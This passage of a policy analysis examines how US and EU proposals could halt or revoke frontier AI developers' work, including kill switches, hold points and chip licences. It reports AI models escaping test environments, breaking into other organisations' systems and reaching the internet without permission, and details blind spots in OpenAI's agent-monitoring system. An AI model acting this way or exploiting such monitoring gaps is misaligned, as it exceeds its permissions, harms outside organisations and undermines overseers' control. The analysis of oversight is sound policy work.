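Representative Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, argues for charters on broader grounds in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026). She opens with a 19-year-old who died after, by her account, ChatGPT gave him false and dangerous medical information about drugs. One death would be far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold for an emergency order. If a company could lose its charter for harming individual customers, the regulator would have many more occasions to act, and these cases would be closer to the ones medical boards handle.

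Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders and Casar bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won a majority. Wilkins reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day, though moderates may not agree. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

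### Shutdown orders and blocked releases

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. A week earlier, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had disclosed a break-in by an AI agent, which turned out to involve OpenAI models that had got out of a test environment.

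A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

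The requirement to build the switch may matter more than the fines, since an order to stop is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. But a switch would be hard to use on copies outside the developer's control, such as weights other people have downloaded or Claude on the Pentagon's systems.

This bill could conflict with the FRONTIER Act if Congress passed both. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department's procedure the only way to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. Without such a reference, a developer that received a shutdown order from DHS could argue in court that the order came from the wrong department.

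In September, the Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill of their own with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge such a decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

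Blocking a release stops the danger earlier than recalling a product, and it disrupts customers less because they have not yet used the model. But it would not stop a company from using the model internally. The duty to prevent catastrophic risks could also be hard to enforce, because after *Jarkesy* a court might require a trial before an agency could penalise a developer for breaching such a general duty.

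An older Senate bill, from Josh Hawley, relies on compulsory testing. It would have the Department of Energy set up a programme within 90 days to test the most powerful systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The main fines in the House bills, by contrast, have only a maximum. Under Hawley's bill, an official who wanted to be lenient could not impose a token fine and would have to decline to bring the case. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee in September 2025.

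### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already lets its regulator take a model off the market, although a company does not need permission to train or release a general-purpose model. A company that trains one with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar chose, must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

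The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. Where necessary, it can ask the company to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under the Act, these are requests, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that ignores one up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can contest the fine in the EU's courts.

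The Commission may hold talks with a company before making a request, and it can accept binding commitments instead of taking further action. The cases of American banks and drug wholesalers suggest that companies will usually prefer to settle this way. A developer forced to withdraw a model would lose only that model's European customers, so the Commission might be more willing to impose withdrawal than a regulator would be to revoke a licence. But withdrawal would do little to reduce a danger that came from the developer's own use of the model in its American data centres.

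### Losing a private certificate

Another approach relies on lawsuits instead of a government licence. A developer can choose to have a private body certify its safety practices, which gives it some legal protection if its models hurt someone. If the certifier withdraws the certificate, the developer loses that protection but may keep operating. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, originally took this approach.

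The penalty for losing the certificate is the extra cost of being sued. Suppose lawsuits would cost Northmoor an average of $50 million a year with a certificate and $200 million without one. Losing the certificate then costs it $150 million a year, which is tiny compared with losing the right to train models. But the certifier can withdraw the certificate without cutting off any hospitals or banks, so it would not be held back by the harm to customers that makes regulators reluctant to revoke the licences of companies that are hard to replace. In the earlier formula, L is much smaller but r could be a good deal higher.

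r could still be low for two reasons. Developers pay the certifier and can choose a more lenient one, so a certifier that withdraws certificates may lose business. Coffee's deterrence trap also makes the threat of losing a certificate weakest for the largest dangers. If a model caused a trillion dollars of harm, the certificate would make little difference to what its developer could pay.

The FRONTIER Act gives legal protection to the assessors rather than the developers. People harmed by a catastrophe could not sue the assessor that passed the model unless they proved wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This protection may encourage cautious organisations to become assessors, but it also removes one reason to be careful, which makes assessors' care depend more on the threat of revocation. That threat is weaker because an assessor that lost its licence would stay immune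 for the assessments it made while licensed.

### Objections to these powers

The main political objection to any of these powers is that a government could use them against companies it dislikes. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. The Sanders and Casar bill looks most exposed to such abuse because the President could dismiss the head of the new department, who would hold every developer's charter, have access to all their systems and decide what counts as advanced AI. The bill's advisory board of experts could object to an abuse but not stop it.

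The FRONTIER Act has better protection. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, publish final orders and justify every renewal. These rules would make a baseless order embarrassing and give the developer something to challenge in court. They would not prevent an unjustified suspension of a few weeks, which might spoil a product launch.

A second objection is that licensing protects the companies that already lead. Large firms can more easily pay for lawyers and inspections and withstand delays. Cappelletti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all asked for more oversight, and it is fair to be suspicious of that. A pause might help these companies most. If they could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to train a new one, they would face no new competitors until the pause ended. The objection has less force against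 the FRONTIER Act, which puts its most expensive duties on the largest companies. But the bill would also stop states from requiring developers to get approval on catastrophic-risk grounds, so companies would have only one government to lobby.

Opponents also worry about China. President Trump describes AI as a race that America must win, and some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied in Roll Call that letting companies set their own limits "is not how this works in any other industry". He adds that the bill would not pause all AI, and it would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, argues that the companies have already promised to stop if their models outgrew their safeguards, but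 have done nothing meaningful to honour this. That is a good argument against relying on promises, but it does not address the worry about China, since an American law would bind only one side until other countries agreed.

Some safety advocates prefer the narrower powers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the kill-switch bill for closing a gap in the law. He gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

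### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Permission needed | Who can remove it or halt work | Grounds | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, assessors | Assessor's licence | Under Secretary of Commerce | Six findings that make revocation compulsory | Left to regulations | Left to regulations and general law |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | None | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Immediate, for up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Hearing decided within 30 days of a request, then federal court |
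| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Company charter, and approval for each deployment | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Violating or evading the ban or pause | Pause starts at once | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | DHS | Emergencies such as loss of control | – | – |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | None | Federal government | Model judged unsafe | Before release | Federal court |
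| EU AI Act (in force) | None, but notification required | European Commission | Breach of duties or serious risk | No fixed deadline | EU courts |
| Private certification | Optional certificate | Private certifier | Failure to meet its standards | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme |

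## Whether revocation would be a credible threat to a frontier developer

The threat of revocation would probably do little by itself to deter a frontier developer. The regulator might never learn of a violation inside the company, and an ordinary revocation case could outlast several generations of models. Narrower powers, such as refusing permission for one training run, would be quicker to use and more credible.

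### What older records can say about five developers

Suppose five developers hold licences for ten years, which makes 50 licence-years. American medical boards take 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 licences. At that rate, the AI regulator would take

50 × 0.81 / 1,000 ≈ 0.04

serious actions in the whole decade, with a 96 per cent chance of taking none. If it revoked licences as often as ATF did in 2024, at 2.5 per 1,000, the chance of no revocations would still be 88 per cent. As with reactors, a decade without a revocation would reveal little about how strict the regulator was.

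The figure of 0.04 is also a poor forecast because it is based on the assumption that regulators would find AI developers in serious violation as rarely as they find doctors to be. They might find violations far more often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission. Suppose the regulator found each developer in serious violation once every two years, or 25 times in total over the decade. If it revoked the licence in 5 per cent of these cases, the rate at which ATF sought revocation for the most important violations before the crackdown, the expected number of revocations would be 1.25. That is about 30 times the first figure, and we cannot determine from the older records which is closer to the truth.

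The older trades are more useful for showing what makes revocation hard.

| Licensees | Number | How the regulator learns of violations | If one closes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors | About 1.5 million licences | Complaints, hospitals and insurers | Patients can usually find another | The doctor's skills |
| American gun dealers | About 46,000 | Inspections, often years apart | Customers can usually drive to another shop | Unsold guns |
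| American reactors | About 95 | Inspectors stationed at every plant | The region loses power it cannot quickly replace | Used fuel |
| American frontier developers | Five to ten | Mostly the developer's own records | Many customers can switch if rivals have enough computing power | Weights that anyone with a copy can run |

Like a nuclear reactor, a frontier developer leaves a danger behind when it stops operating, but outsiders see little more of its daily work than ATF sees of a gun shop's.

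### Seeing inside the company

A licensing regulator would have to know how a developer trains its models and uses them internally, as well as what it releases. Some of the best evidence on how hard this is comes from a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August 2026, one employee each from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system. They could read the company's code and interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

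*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that evaluators estimated 75 to 94 per cent of the agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The figure was 99.2 per cent for the company's internal coding agents, but the monitor skipped moments when an agent condensed its memory, which left about 10 per cent of the eligible coding traffic unwatched from May to July. When the review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's staff had already found the memory gap, and they fixed it during the review. The company says it has patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked this.

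This review measured how well OpenAI watches its own models. A regulator would also have to find out what OpenAI saw. Let m be the chance that a developer notices a dangerous event, and t the chance that the regulator then hears about it. If the regulator has no other source,

d = m × t.

If m is 0.8 and t is 0.5, the regulator detects 40 per cent of events. Perfect monitoring by the company would raise that only to 50 per cent. When a developer deliberately skips a test, m is 1, so the regulator's chance of detecting it equals t.

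Outside scrutiny can lead a developer to find incidents that its own searches missed. Anthropic disclosed three of its four break-ins in July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A regulator that waited for the company's reports would have learned of the January break-in about seven months late.

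Government testers can also find problems themselves. The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Mythos 5. In nine runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But such tests would not reveal a model that a developer kept to itself.

Developers currently set the terms on which outsiders review them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. In November METR published a deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent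 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers, which is a fair reason to keep them from the public but not from an inspector bound to secrecy.

The visits are also short. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face break-in, according to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The monitoring review took two people three weeks, or about 240 hours if they worked normal hours. The NRC spends about 25 times as many hours on each reactor every year.

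A licensing law could give inspectors a permanent right to enter, read logs and question staff. Legislators have been reluctant to require even outside evaluation. New York and California both dropped that requirement from their AI laws before enacting them, although Illinois kept it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Staffing would be another problem. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, supports giving evaluators access to internal models but doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand them. Private evaluators could help, though Lorica points out that before the financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks selling them.

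Specially designed chips could make some violations much easier to detect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that keeps signed records of the chip's work. Suppose Northmoor's chips could perform 10^27 operations in a month, and the records account for 95 per cent of that. At most 5 × 10^25 operations are unexplained, so Northmoor cannot have secretly trained a model past a threshold of 10^26 that month. It could still spread a secret run over several months, so the regulator would have to add up the unexplained operations from each month. The regulator also could not tell from the records whether a model was safe, because nobody can yet define safety precisely enough for a chip to check.

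### Cases that outlast the models

AI models improve while lawyers prepare. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If that continued, a case lasting t months would end when horizons were

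2^(t / 3.6)

times as long as at the start. The table applies this to cases from other fields.

| Procedure | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency revocation, including appeals | 70 days at most | 1.6 times |
| DEA order to final decision, 2012 average | 366 days | 10 times |
| Tesla, charges to decision | 25 months | 120 times |
| California doctors, average whole case | 1,131 days | 1,300 times |

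The larger figures are not forecasts, since few trends this steep last for three years. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves were much less certain. But the horizon mostly measures work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), so a model with ten times the horizon is not ten times as dangerous. Still, a regulator that took a year to decide would probably be ruling on a model that the developer had already replaced.

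One fix is to issue short licences that expire unless the regulator renews them. Prolonging a case would then hurt the developer instead of helping it. Congress would have to override the rule in section 558(c) that keeps an old licence in force while the agency considers a renewal. Alternatively, it could require a separate licence for each training run, since the rule protects only activities of a continuing nature. But an understaffed regulator could then halt a careful developer merely by falling behind. A firm deadline for each decision would help, but if a missed deadline meant automatic approval, developers would again have a reason to delay.

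Hold points are probably better, because the regulator decides before any harm occurs. Northmoor might need permission before starting a large training run, again halfway through, and again before its staff used the model to build a successor. A two-week hold would be expensive if its chips sat idle, but it could use them for other work. The regulator would also find it easier to refuse permission, since no customers would depend on the model yet. OpenAI has shown that a developer can interrupt its work for safety. Lorica describes how it paused some training in September 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, after an internal model had exploited a network fault to reach the internet. Lorica is generally wary of new regulation but considers short delays for safety testing reasonable. He is less convinced by proposals to make developers release a model publicly three to nine months before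 using it in their own research, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's training systems.

Neither repair stops a developer that ignores the regulator. For that, researchers have proposed chips that need a renewable cryptographic licence, a digital permission that nobody but the regulator can issue. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a system that would work like this:

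1. The regulator signs a licence with a secret key. The licence names one chip, so the developer cannot use it on others.
2. The chip checks the signature and unlocks a set amount of computing.
3. A meter on the chip counts the work done.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

The licence has to expire because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a stop signal, as Petrie and colleagues point out, but cannot forge a renewal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small locks throughout each chip, all of which would need recent authorisation.

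Even a short licence can allow a whole training run. Suppose Northmoor has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than 12 days, so a 30-day licence would let Northmoor finish two such runs before the regulator could refuse a renewal. The regulator could avoid this by licensing a number of operations instead, such as a tenth of the run at a time.

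These chips are still a research project. Owners keep them in their own buildings and may have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to tamper with them, and O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to tampering among the open problems. Congress is considering a more modest step, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are but would not stop anyone from using them. The semiconductor industry's trade association called even this "potentially infeasible", although Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

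For now, a regulator could order cloud companies to cut off a developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such an order does not cover computers the developer owns, and that customers can move to providers in countries with looser rules. Cloud cut-offs and chip licences would also only speed up enforcement, and someone would still have to decide that the developer should stop.

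### Who would suffer from a closure

Closing a frontier developer would disrupt its customers, including any military users, and could wipe out its investors' stakes. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, so a regulator that closed it would anger savers as well as venture capitalists.

Even so, a frontier developer is easier to replace than a reactor. A hospital can often switch its software to a rival's model, but replacing a reactor may require building another power station. The rivals' spare capacity, S in the earlier formula, depends largely on computing power, some of which a closure would free. Data centres that had served the closed company could run its competitors' models for the same customers, much as Arthur Andersen's auditors moved to other firms. Switching would be slowest for customers that had built their systems around one model and for the military. The Pentagon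 allowed itself up to six months to replace Claude.

This works only if the rivals are safer. In 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. A regulator that closed one company for such a failure would have to explain why it left the other open. If it closed both, S would collapse. Regulators may therefore be least willing to revoke licences for the industry's most common failures.

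A ban on one unreleased model or training run avoids most of this cost. A cap on the computing power used for training would restrict the developer more without interrupting existing services, like the limits on Boeing's production and TD's assets. The regulator would need to lower the cap over time as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a cap of 10^26 operations would allow abilities that take 8 × 10^26 operations today.

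If a developer kept failing, a court could appoint a manager to run the company while closing it down. American courts already appoint such managers, called receivers, for some troubled companies. Northmoor's manager would stop all training on the first day but keep existing models running for perhaps six months while customers moved to other providers. In the earlier example, closing Northmoor after its third security failure would have prevented $4 billion of harm but cost $9 billion, so the regulator had no reason to do it. If a manager reduced the cost to $3 billion, the benefit of revocation would exceed its cost by $1 billion, and Northmoor should expect it.

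The plan would fail if the engineers who keep the models running left for rivals in the first week. A licensing law could require each developer to prepare a closure plan and set aside money to pay these engineers to stay. The manager would also have to be careful about selling the business to a competitor, because the remaining developers would then be even harder to replace.

### What a closed developer leaves behind

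Northmoor would still have its model weights after revocation. An AI regulator could replace the licence with one that allowed the company only to store the weights, as the NRC did with the fuel at Indian Point 1. Under the new licence, the company would have to encrypt the weights, record every access and admit inspectors.

Weights are harder to guard than fuel because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so an inspector cannot detect the theft by checking that the weights are still there. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. A stolen copy would then be useless on any other machine unless the thief also had the key. The developer would have to encrypt the weights from the start, because encryption cannot protect copies that have already leaked.

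Northmoor's staff would take their knowledge with them, which could be an improvement if they joined a more careful company. If the managers responsible started a new company, the regulator would need to recognise them, as ATF does with former gun dealers. That should be easier than for ATF because there would be so few applicants.

Foreign competition weakens the case for revocation against some dangers more than others. If Northmoor lost its licence because it left its weights unguarded, closing it would remove that security risk whatever companies abroad did. But if the danger is that a model with a certain ability exists, closing one American company only delays the danger until somebody else builds such a model.

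### Proving a violation in court

If a developer challenged the revocation of its licence, the case could depend on evidence that experts interpret differently. For example, experts could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed one of its safety thresholds. The company says it will have crossed this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason for the increase.

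METR's study found that the current pace is about twice the earlier one (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the study that Anthropic has probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

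If this threshold were a licence condition, the regulator would have to prove a breach with an estimate whose range includes both breach and compliance. It could much more easily prove a breach of conditions that a judge can check, such as whether the developer encrypted its weights, ran a required test or let inspectors in. These conditions are cruder, and a developer could meet them all and still build something dangerous. A regulator could use them as grounds for revocation and leave the harder judgements to hold points.

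Hold points would also reduce the problem of stays. A stay lets a developer keep training after a revocation, but it would not give Northmoor permission for a run that the regulator had never approved. Northmoor would have to persuade a judge to order the regulator to approve the run, which judges are usually more reluctant to do than to grant a stay. It would also find it harder to show irreparable harm, because it would be losing time rather than its whole business.

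### Keeping the power from becoming a weapon

An official who can stop a developer in an afternoon for safety reasons can also punish one for criticising the government, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now controls the release of new models under a framework it has refused to publish. Its hypothetical example is of officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. The paper accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but calls for compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision.

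Publishing the criteria would help most against selective enforcement, because a company could point to a rival that had done the same thing and kept its permission. An independent finding of danger would make it harder to invent a reason. Suppose three bodies must each judge whether a developer is dangerous, and two must agree before the government can stop it. If each has a 10 per cent chance of acting in bad faith, independently of the others, the chance that at least two do is

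3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or about 3 per cent. If each correctly recognises a real danger 80 per cent of the time, two or more will do so about 90 per cent of the time. In this example the vote makes abuse rarer and justified action more likely. But the calculation fails if the three answer to the same person, and after *Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss the heads of all three if they were federal agencies. At least one finding should therefore come from outside the executive branch, for instance from a judge or an independent evaluator.

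To protect the public, the developer's suspension could stay in force while a judge decided within days whether there was an emergency that justified it, as happens when a pilot appeals to the NTSB. A baseless suspension would then last about a week, though even that could disrupt a launch.

Chip licences need the strongest safeguards. A company that receives an unlawful order today can refuse it and fight in court, but it could not refuse if its chips had stopped working. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules for such chips could exert great power with very little effort. They suggest requiring several governments to sign each licence, or letting chips without a current licence keep performing a basic set of safe tasks. The second safeguard would also protect customers if the permitted tasks included running existing models.

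### What developers would expect

Action against one developer seems able to change another's behaviour within weeks. On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Sam Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had taken note of Anthropic's treatment. That is very likely, though OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway. The episode is weaker evidence about safety, because the change was to the timing of a launch.

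Recent AI legislation gives developers less reason to fear revocation. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. According to CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. The toughest state proposals have failed, while milder ones have become law. Developers also know that an election can reverse a policy, as one did for gun dealers in 2025.

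A regulator could build a reputation faster through hold points than through revocations. Suppose five developers each start two large training runs a year, with two hold points in each run. The regulator would make 200 decisions in a decade. If it refused or delayed one in ten, developers would see it stop a powerful company 20 times, compared with the 0.04 serious actions that the doctors' rate predicts.

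Hold points would still need a severe penalty, because a developer could go ahead without permission. The threat of revocation is most credible for that offence, because training without permission would be easier to prove than carelessness, and a developer that had ignored a refusal could hardly argue that a milder order would be enough.
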